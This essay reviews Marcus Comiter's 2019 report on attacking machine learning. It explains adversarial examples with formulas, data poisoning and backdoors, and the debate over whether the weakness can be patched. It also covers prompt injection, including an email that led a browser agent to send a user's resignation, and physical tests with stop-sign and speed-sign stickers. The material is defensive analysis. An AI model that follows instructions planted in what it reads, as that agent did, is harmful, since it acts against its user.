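# Marcus Comiter's "Attacking Artificial Intelligence": the claim that AI has a security flaw that cannot be patched

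## The 2019 report and the attacks it describes

Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* is a policy report on the security of machine learning, the family of techniques behind most current AI systems. The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research center at the Harvard Kennedy School, published it in August 2019. Comiter wrote it for policymakers, politicians, industry leaders and the cybersecurity community. He was then a non-resident fellow at the center and a doctoral candidate in computer science at Harvard, working on machine learning, wireless networks and security. By the fall of 2021, according to the Belfer Center's *Center Alumni Tapped to Serve the Nation* (2021), he had finished his doctorate and was running the data science and AI engineering division of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for speeding the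 military's adoption of AI.

The report's thesis is that an attacker can make a machine learning system fail by altering its inputs or corrupting the data it learns from, even when its programmers made no mistake. Comiter traces the weakness to the way such systems learn. He concludes that nobody can currently patch it, which would mean changing the software to remove the flaw while leaving the rest working as before. He therefore recommends that regulators require "AI security compliance" programs, which are sets of protective practices, for government AI and high-risk private uses.

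Comiter calls the threat an "AI attack" and defines it as the purposeful manipulation of an AI system to make it malfunction. The attacker may want to cause damage, for instance by making a self-driving car ignore a stop sign, or to hide something, such as terrorist propaganda that a social network's filter would otherwise block. A less obvious aim is to discredit the system. If a security camera keeps raising the alarm over stray cats, its owners may switch it off, and an intruder can then walk in.

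### How a classifier learns

Most of the report's examples involve classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". To build one, developers collect training data, often thousands of photographs that people have already labeled, and run a training algorithm over it. The algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program's answers on the training data come close to the labels, so nobody writes the decision rules by hand. The final numbers and the arithmetic that applies them to a new input make up the model. The model is stored as an ordinary file, which a thief can copy or replace.

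Given enough photographs of stop signs, in varied light and from different angles, the algorithm learns regularities in the pixels, such as large areas of red and the outlines of four letters. The resulting model may be very accurate, but it has only statistical associations between pixel patterns and a label, with no concept of a sign. Comiter calls these patterns "brittle" because they work on inputs that resemble the training data but can fail on inputs that differ in ways the data didn't cover. He concedes in a footnote that some commercial systems add hand-designed rules and safeguards to the learned model, though he thinks these systems may still be open to attack.

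### Input attacks

An input attack, which researchers usually call an evasion attack, leaves the model unchanged. The attacker takes an input that the model gets right, works out which small changes would push the model toward a wrong label, and submits the altered input. The changes must stay within the limits of the situation, such as what a camera can pick up or what a human moderator would notice. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for such an altered input in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that changes too small to see could alter an image classifier's prediction.

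A well-known recipe for choosing the changes comes from a paper that Comiter cites. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the pixel values), and x′ is the altered one. The correct label is y, and θ stands for the model's parameters. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel's value rose slightly. The sign function reduces each entry in that list to its direction, +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) is the amount by which every pixel changes. Training also uses gradients, but it changes θ to lower the loss on fixed data, whereas the attack keeps θ fixed and changes the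 input to raise the loss.

The paper's demonstration became the field's standard example. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the method shifted every pixel by an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the network labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person could see no difference between the two pictures. (Comiter's version of the figure has "monkey" for "gibbon".) The method also raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. That test used a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which still leaves the digits easy for people to read.

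Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter using a linear classifier, the simplest kind, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total score is positive or negative. If the input has n numbers, the weights have an average size of m, and the attacker moves every number by ε in the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong answer, the score shifts by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each one changes only slightly.

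Take a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. With three color values per pixel it has 150,528 inputs. Let the average weight size be 0.01, and let the attacker move each input by 1/255, a single step on the 8-bit scale, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. The score falls by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

A picture that scored +3, and so was labeled a "stop sign", now scores about −2.9 and gets the other label. Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because the increases and decreases would nearly cancel. If all the weights were 0.01 in size, random noise would typically shift the score by around 0.015, about 390 times less than the attacker's change does. A model can therefore classify grainy photographs correctly and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

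Deep neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same sum to apply, since designers favor near-linear components that are easy to train. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception. It also describes stronger successors to the one-step method, such as projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and pulls the input back within the allowed limit after each one. Researchers are still working on the theory, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

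Comiter sorts input attacks by whether a human can perceive the alteration and whether the target is a physical object or a digital file.

| | Physical target | Digital target |
|---|---|---|
| Perceivable | Tape on a stop sign; patterned eyeglass frames | Glasses pasted onto a photograph of a celebrity |
| Imperceivable | A 3D-printed turtle whose shell pattern makes a classifier report a rifle | The panda image |

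The axes constrain the attacker in different ways. A model senses a physical object through a camera or microphone, which may lose fine detail, so the pattern often has to be coarser. A digital file reaches the model as the attacker left it, so the changes can be as fine as single pixel values. A visible alteration doesn't have to look suspicious. People ignore graffiti and worn signs, and they may notice odd glasses or a strange T-shirt logo without suspecting an attack.

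### What the attacker needs to know

Comiter ranks input attacks from easiest to hardest by what the attacker can obtain. An attacker who has the model can use textbook optimization and free software to find changes to an input that fool it. Companies and researchers publish many models, and organizations that do not regard a model as sensitive may guard the file poorly. An attacker who has only the training dataset can train a copy of the model, craft an adversarial example against the copy and use it on the original. An attacker who has neither can gather similar data and train a copy on that.

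Copies are useful because adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that examples made for one network also caused errors in networks with different numbers of layers or different training data. How well they transfer varies. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a second digit classifier partly on adversarial examples and used it to attack an ordinary one. The ordinary classifier misclassified 40.9% of those inputs, compared with 89.4% when the attack used the classifier's own gradients.

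Comiter's next level down is an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, as any customer of a commercial image-recognition service does. The attacker can use those outputs to learn which changes to an input help. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The lowest level is trial and error, as when someone trying to beat a content filter keeps uploading altered versions until one stays up.

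Comiter says that this last attacker has no access to the model's output. That overstates the handicap, because the attacker can see whether the upload stays up, which is an output. Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that even in attacks that supposedly require no knowledge, the attacker knows what task the system performs, and so roughly what data it learned from and what kinds of change it will register. Researchers divide this range of attacker knowledge and access into three categories. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little beyond the ability to submit queries, and a gray-box attacker falls in between.

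### Poisoning attacks

A poisoning attack corrupts a model while it is being made, so the system is flawed before anyone uses it. The attack may lower the model's accuracy overall or create a blind spot, so that an aircraft detector, for example, misses one type of enemy plane. It may also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. Backdoors are hard to find by ordinary testing because the model behaves normally on every input without the trigger.

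The most direct of Comiter's three routes of attack is to tamper with the dataset. He imagines a face-recognition system that should open a door for Alice but not for Bob. Before training, an attacker replaces some of the photographs labeled "Alice" with photographs of Bob. The training algorithm works as intended, but it has only the labeled photographs to learn from, so the model learns to identify Bob as Alice too and opens the door for him.

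An attacker who knows how an organization gathers its data may be able to corrupt the dataset without breaking into it. The attacker changes what there is to collect, so equipment that is working correctly records misleading data. Comiter expects this threat to end the habit of collecting everything available and trusting it. Datasets are also hard to check because they routinely hold millions of samples, many from public sources.

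Attackers can also target the training algorithm. Comiter's example is federated learning, in which many users' devices each train a small model on private data and a central system combines the results. This protects privacy because the data never leave the devices, but it also lets a malicious participant control the data and software on one device and send in doctored results. Researchers had already planted backdoors this way by 2018.

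The remaining route is to alter or replace the stored model after training. This requires an ordinary computer break-in and works no matter how carefully the training data was handled. Comiter calls this "Model Poisoning", though he also uses the term for attacks on federated learning, as the NIST taxonomy does. His scheme omits privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model without causing a malfunction. Biggio and Roli include them, as does the NIST taxonomy.

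### The five exposed areas

Comiter names five areas as the most urgent. Content filters come first because they handle digital files, where invisible changes are easiest to make, and because nobody is alerted when a filter misses something. The volume of content is also so large that people can check little of it. He cites Facebook's removal of 21 million pieces of lewd content in the first quarter of 2018, 96% of which its algorithms had flagged.

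An enemy can capture military drones and weapons with the models still on board. Military datasets are expensive, so the services have reason to share them, and a single theft or poisoning could then affect many systems. Police departments face similar threats with fewer resources. Most are small, buy their systems from private vendors and cannot insist on strong security.

The fourth area is human work handed over to AI, such as driving and checking identities at airports. Comiter points to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its system failed to detect a person in the road. That was an accident, so it shows only the harm a failure can cause. He adds that when many firms rent the same model from one supplier, the supplier may be able to afford better protection, but a successful attack works against all of them.

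Civil society, the fifth area, differs from the others because the AI system's failure may be a good outcome. Comiter's example is China's use of face recognition to track Uighur Muslims in Xinjiang. Glasses that defeat such a system would protect a Uighur from the state, but they would also protect a kidnapper from the police. He calls AI attacks "dual use" for this reason and suggests that human rights organizations should teach people about them. Publishing a defense against AI attacks would likewise help both American companies and governments that use AI for repression.

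### Wilson's objection to the name

Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, responded within weeks. In the Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), posted on September 8, he called the report "pretty decent" and the problems it described "very real". Like Comiter, he described machine learning as surprisingly brittle. His one quibble was with the term "AI attack". He said specialists used the term "adversarial learning", and that searching for it would lead readers to all the relevant academic work, while searching for Comiter's term would turn up nothing.

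The quibble has some substance. Comiter's main text presents the problem as obscure, the concern of "a tiny subfield of yet another subfield", and says that physical objects can now be used in cyberattacks for the first time. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a learned filter. Even before that, others had fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material. By 2017 Biggio and Roli could count more than 150 papers in two years on countermeasures alone. Comiter's footnotes do cite the central papers, so a careful reader could find the literature.

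Wilson also recommended his Northeastern colleague Alina Oprea as an expert. She later co-wrote the 2025 NIST taxonomy, which uses the name "adversarial machine learning" and calls Comiter's input attacks "evasion".

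## The argument that the weakness cannot be patched

Comiter argues that attacks on AI do not require a mistake by a programmer or a user. Ordinary software vulnerabilities usually begin with such a mistake, which a programmer can correct once someone finds it.

Comiter gives three reasons why the weakness cannot be patched. Models learn brittle patterns, they depend wholly on their training data, and nobody fully understands what deep neural networks have learned. "We cannot reliably fix what we do not understand," he writes. This lack of understanding also makes it hard to tell whether someone has tampered with a model, or whether a failing model is under attack or just performing badly.

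### Three claims in one word

"Unpatchable" can mean that no edit to the code removes the flaw, that nobody has a complete defense yet, or that no complete defense is possible. Comiter moves between these claims without saying so. His summary refers to limitations that "currently cannot be fixed", and in his introduction he grants that researchers may find a "technical silver bullet" for some of them. He ends the technical chapter with "no perfect technical fixes". When he later discusses AI attacks as weapons, he calls the flaw "un-patchable" and "permanent", and says there is "by definition, no way to protect against" it.

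Some of Comiter's recommendations require stronger claims than others. Compliance programs make sense if no complete defense exists today, because organizations can only use the defenses available when they deploy a model. His suggestion that a government loses little by exploiting such a flaw instead of reporting it depends on the stronger assumption that the system's owner could do nothing useful with the warning.

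The claim about code edits is the easiest to accept. In July 2022 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford cyber policy program held a workshop on how AI vulnerabilities compare with ordinary ones. The workshop report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), said that "patching" a model may mean retraining it, which can be expensive and can make it worse on normal inputs, and that sometimes even retraining may not be feasible. It listed three other differences. Developers struggle to predict the flaws because they arise from the interaction of data and training algorithm. The flaws may appear or disappear as a company updates its model. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may or may not be attacking it.

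Even so, the participants saw no need for a separate system to handle AI vulnerabilities. They thought the existing procedures for cataloging, scoring and disclosing software flaws were probably broad enough to cover many AI flaws too, provided security staff worked with machine learning specialists. They expected organizations to spend more effort on reducing risk and less on removing the underlying flaw. Comiter's contrast between bugs and AI attacks therefore holds for repair, but it doesn't show that AI falls outside ordinary security management.

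### Why the patterns are brittle

Comiter argues that models are brittle because a dataset is finite while an attacker can invent endless variations, which gives the attacker "an inherent advantage". This doesn't follow, because sunlight, shade and viewing angle also produce endless variations of a stop sign, and he accepts that a model can learn to handle those from a finite set of photographs. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows that for some idealized kinds of high-dimensional data, there is a function that fits every training example, whatever the labels, and whose output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly. Finite data therefore doesn't rule out a stable model, and we still need to explain why ordinary training produces an unstable one.

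*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that brittle patterns help a model predict the label. Training rewards accuracy alone, so the model picks up any pattern that improves its predictions, including patterns that people can't see and that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change. The paper called these brittle patterns "non-robust features".

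They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture very slightly so that an existing model would assign it to a different class, then labeled it with that class. Every picture of a dog, for example, might be labeled "cat" even though it still looked like a dog. They trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labeled photographs. It got 43.7% right, against about 10% for guessing. A model that relied on what people see in the pictures would have done worse than guessing, because the visible content was always paired with the wrong label in training. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

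In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an already robust model to build a training set that kept mainly the features the model relied on. Ordinary training on that set produced a classifier that was much harder to fool, so the learning algorithm alone doesn't explain the vulnerability. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that had doubted the findings later replicated and extended them. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes, since another researcher had built adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features. They also described a simple case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but standard training doesn't find it.

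This evidence supports Comiter's description of the patterns as brittle, but it undercuts his account of what models lack. He says that models aren't "intelligent" and have no baseline knowledge, which was fair for an image classifier in 2019. Today's language models can explain what a stop sign is for and carry out long tasks in a web browser, but attackers still fool them. In Comiter's own historical analogy, the German analysts whom the Allies deceived with inflatable tanks in 1944 also knew what a tank was. Lack of knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation, although he may still be right that the weakness cannot be patched.

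### Whether any classifier could be safe

The strongest claim, that no complete defense is possible, needs a mathematical argument, and Comiter doesn't supply one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) came closest to providing one in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They treated an image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube, which a classifier divides into one region per label. In high dimensions, almost every point in the cube lies close to any region that fills at least half of it. If a label's region fills half the cube or less, the other labels together fill at least half, so a typical point is close to one with a different label.

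They proved that a random image from such a class is either misclassified already or within distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. U is the peak density of the class, which measures how tightly its images cluster. It equals 1 if they spread evenly over the cube.

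The paper's demonstration uses ε = 10. At that distance the factor multiplying U is about 2 × 10⁻²⁷⁵, so adversarial examples are practically certain unless U is near 10²⁷⁴. U can easily be that large in high dimensions. If the 224-by-224-pixel color images in a class used only 99% of the range of each of their 150,528 values, U would be at least 10⁶⁵⁷, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Real images cluster far more tightly than that, because neighboring pixels tend to be alike. Adversarial examples may still exist in such a case, but this proof doesn't show that they do.

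Shafahi and colleagues point out this escape themselves. Another is to let the classifier answer "I don't know", though an attacker could then make it useless by forcing that answer. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that if natural images sit far from the boundaries of their regions, the geometry of typical points doesn't explain why small changes fool real classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the dataset, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. But they suspect that for complex images the limits are worse than intuition suggests.

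For Bubeck and Sellke, robustness has a price in model size. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input moves. Take n training examples of d numbers each, and a model with p parameters. If the model fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels would allow an honest predictor to do, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

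√(nd/p)

leaving out factors for the noise and some logarithms. With one parameter per example, the constant for the 784-pixel digits of MNIST is at least about 28. Bringing it down to about 1 takes roughly 784 times as many parameters.

The proof assumes noisy labels, parameters of limited size and data that satisfy "isoperimetry", a condition under which smooth functions rarely stray far from their average. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removed two of these assumptions, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extended the law to more kinds of data and models. Bubeck and Sellke also estimated that a robust model for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called this estimate highly speculative. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness had 100 million to a billion. The law makes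 size necessary for robustness but not sufficient, and it concerns the fit to training data, so a huge model could meet the bound and still fail on new images. The law is at least compatible with the hope that robustness is possible with much larger models.

### Poisoned data and models that nobody can audit

Comiter's point about dependence on data applies mainly to poisoning, which requires a way to tamper with the data or the model. An organization can prevent some of these attacks by recording where its data came from, limiting who can change it, and checking the deployed model file against a trusted copy. Comiter agrees that conventional security helps here. These measures don't stop an attacker who alters the inputs to a model that hasn't been poisoned.

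His point about opacity is also too broad. Opacity makes a model hard to audit, but it isn't what makes the model vulnerable. He contrasts neural networks with more explainable methods such as regression. The linear classifier in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of adversarial examples is just as easy to inspect as those methods, yet an attacker can use its weights to fool it.

Later theoretical work on auditing goes further than Comiter did. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. In one construction, the firm adds a check based on digital signatures, the cryptography that proves who wrote a message. Under standard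 cryptographic assumptions, the bank then has no feasible way to find even one input on which the model differs from the clean version, however many times it queries the model.

In another construction, the firm follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. The bank then can't detect the backdoor even if it has the weights and training data. The researchers proved this for two simple kinds of model, not for the large networks now in use. The result is a problem for certification, because a model in which every input has an adversarial example could be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one.

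These proofs concern a dishonest trainer, and they rule out detection but not every remedy. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the firm used them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed that a user can provably weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it for some tasks, depending on the mathematical structure of the correct labels.

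An attacker who can only poison labels has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observes that such a backdoor works only if the training procedure can learn the trigger rule from the poisoned examples. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. In tests on four language models, the attack's success and the defender's recovery of the rule rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of triggers, and that set may be the hardest thing to get.

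### What defenses achieve

The standard defense against input attacks is adversarial training. At each step the developer searches for the alteration that most damages the model's answer, then adjusts the parameters to do better on the altered input:

minimize over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y)

As in the fast gradient sign method, J is the loss and θ the parameters. The maximum runs over every alteration δ within a chosen limit. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, this discourages the model from using patterns that an attacker could reverse.

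Researchers judge the result by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within the limit. On MNIST it can reach about 95%, but CIFAR-10 is harder. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defenses, the leading CIFAR-10 model of 2024 scored about 94% on unaltered pictures and 74% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained it, estimated that people would get only about 90% of such altered pictures right, because some no longer clearly show the original object. The remaining gap is wide for a task that ordinary models have nearly solved, and the score covers only this kind of alteration.

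A defense that tested as robust can also fail when someone invents a better attack. Shafahi and colleagues recount that early adversarial training stopped the one-step attack used in training but failed against attacks that took several steps. In 2018, one project broke a group of defenses from a leading conference.

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its resistance to small changes can be proved. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each and returns the label that most copies receive. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so a large enough majority can't flip. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share q of the copies receives the winning label, no change shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(q) can alter that label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the guaranteed distance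 is 0.64.

That is a short distance. Moving every value in a 224-by-224 color image by one step out of 255, as in the linear example earlier, covers a distance of 1.52, so the proof wouldn't cover even an invisible change to every pixel, let alone a piece of tape. Adding more noise extends the guarantee but makes the picture harder to classify. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also say that a malicious trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor to survive it.

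Language models have fared no better. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses and found that attackers who adapted to each one defeated most of them.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is a test of Comiter's thesis that he couldn't have planned for. An attacker places instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A job applicant, for example, might hide a line in a résumé that tells a screening model to approve them.

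The attack resembles SQL injection, a long-standing problem in web security. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor can type SQL, the database's command language, and make the database run it. Programmers can fix this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

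In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterized queries that mitigate SQL injection. A model receives a single stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal boundary between instructions and data. Developers can train it to favor its user's instructions, or mark untrusted passages, but both methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. He thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the same way. His argument is close to Comiter's, but he defines the cause better and words his claim more carefully.

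OpenAI largely agrees. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training an automated attacker against the company's own browser agent, which can click and type on a user's behalf. One of the attacker's emails led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and released the new version. Although it can fix particular vulnerabilities this way, the company still considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams against people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly look like social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories.

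Results from later in 2026 show progress but no solution. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive through outside content. If the second figure were the model's chance of resisting each independent attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 24 attempts. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported that training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quoted Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organization, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

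### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Lohn (2020) gives the best reply to Comiter in *Hacking AI*. He agrees that developers often can't patch machine learning flaws like ordinary software, but he expects robustness to come from the system around the model, which can prevent harm when attackers fool the model. If an attacker makes a car's camera read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, the car may still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic, or because a fixed rule forbids it to cross a blind intersection at speed. Attackers can defeat several safeguards at once, so redundancy lowers the risk without removing it.

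The same approach suits language models that use tools. David C recommends non-AI controls on what the system may do, and passes on the rule that when a model reads material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading a stranger's email could not then send money. The 2025 NIST taxonomy likewise suggests that designers assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) cautions that choices about memory, tool permissions and delegation between agents can contain these weaknesses or amplify them.

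Debenedetti and colleagues turned the idea into a working design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as an address, but it has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every action. Text hidden in an email can corrupt a value, but it can't add a step to the program, and the policy can stop a corrupted value from reaching a sensitive tool.

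On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest drop in exchange for a guarantee that retraining has not provided. However, the guarantee depends on someone writing good policies, and it covers the system's actions but not the accuracy of what it tells the user. If a user asks for a summary of a malicious email, the second model can still produce a false one, and the user may act on it.

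## How practical the attacks are outside the laboratory

A weakness in a model becomes a threat only when somebody wants to exploit it, can reach the system, and has no easier way to get the same result. Comiter's short chapter on practicality deals mostly with the skill the attacks require. He expects skeptics to say that the attacks are too sophisticated for most people, and he answers with deepfakes, which are fake videos made with AI. The technique came out of advanced research, but amateurs were soon using it to make fake celebrity pornography because someone had packaged it as an app and ordinary gaming computers could run it.

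Comiter expected AI attacks to spread. Free software for crafting adversarial examples existed by 2019, and he thought turning it into a one-click tool would be "a weekend project". If a company offers its content filter through a web interface, an app could query it and return a version of a picture that gets through.

This answers the doubt about skill but doesn't show that the other conditions are met. Someone making a deepfake can judge whether it is convincing by watching it, but an attacker needs to know how the target system responds, which is easy to learn from a public web service and much harder to learn from a drone. The chapter also doesn't explain why an attacker would choose this method over a cruder one.

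### The stop sign experiment

Comiter's report opens with a terrorist who needs only electrical tape and good walking shoes. In this scenario, a few pieces of tape turn a stop sign into a green light "in the eyes of a self-driving ...", and taping signs at the largest intersections of major cities would paralyze transportation for about $1.50. His source is an experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017).

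The team trained one classifier to recognize 17 common American road signs, and it was 91% accurate on its test images. They trained another on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and it was 95.7% accurate. With full access to both models, the researchers searched for a single pattern that would fool the classifier across many photographs of a sign, taken from different distances and angles. They confined the pattern to the sign's surface and to colors that a printer can reproduce.

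They then photographed the altered signs from fixed positions 5 to 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car, approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth video frame. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier gave the label they had chosen in advance.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Label produced | Success, stationary | Success, drive-by |
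|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the whole sign | American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers imitating graffiti lettering | American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The chosen label was always a speed limit. Both classifiers were trained only on road signs, so neither could have output "green light", and Comiter misdescribes the result each time he uses the phrase. He also describes one two-inch piece of white tape on the sign's upper corner, but the researchers used a set of black and white stickers. Six months before his report appeared, DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had correctly described the false label as a 45 mph sign.

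The mistake barely changes the danger, since a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign will not stop either. A bigger problem is that the researchers did not test the attack on a self-driving car. They cropped each image by hand to match the clean pictures used to design the attack. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the rate at which the attack produced the intended label fell to an average of 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still gave a wrong answer at least 90% of the time.

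A car's pictures aren't cropped to the sign, so it needs a detector, a model that both finds the sign in the whole scene and identifies it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), as showing that the best detectors of the time resisted these stickers. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method could fool a detector called YOLO.

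### Tests on production cars

Researchers soon began testing attacks on cars that people could buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs, designed without access to the car's model, consistently fooled a commercial camera system in real driving.

The security company McAfee published a road test in February 2020, after 18 months of work on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. Its researchers began with stop signs but switched to speed limit signs, because cars of the time did not brake for stop signs on their own. Stickers designed to fool the researchers' own classifier fooled the Mobileye camera almost immediately. The researchers then reduced the stickers to a two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera read the sign as 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate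 the car toward that speed before the driver braked.

McAfee's tape test came closer to Comiter's scenario than anything else in this line of work, but the car adopted the false speed limit only when the driver switched on cruise control with a double tap of the lever. According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. A newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 vehicle did not make the mistake, though McAfee tested it only briefly. McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time", and Claims Journal (2020) reported that the company saw no serious risk to motorists. A 3 with a longer middle bar also looks somewhat like an 8, so the tape may have worked more like a forged digit than like the subtle patterns in the panda image.

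Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They took three published attacks meant to hide a sign from a car, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and designed the patterns using two publicly available detectors. They then drove four recent car models from leading brands at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a parking structure. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, three times each.

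Two of the 30 combinations worked on every try, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over from one academic model to another. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. That car also recognized speed limits, but no attack fooled it about them.

Wang and colleagues think one major reason is that many cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reported the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the camera might recognize it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it succeeds at all ten only 35% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign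 that doesn't exist, because a single false detection is enough. With an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments, that attack succeeds 65% of the time.

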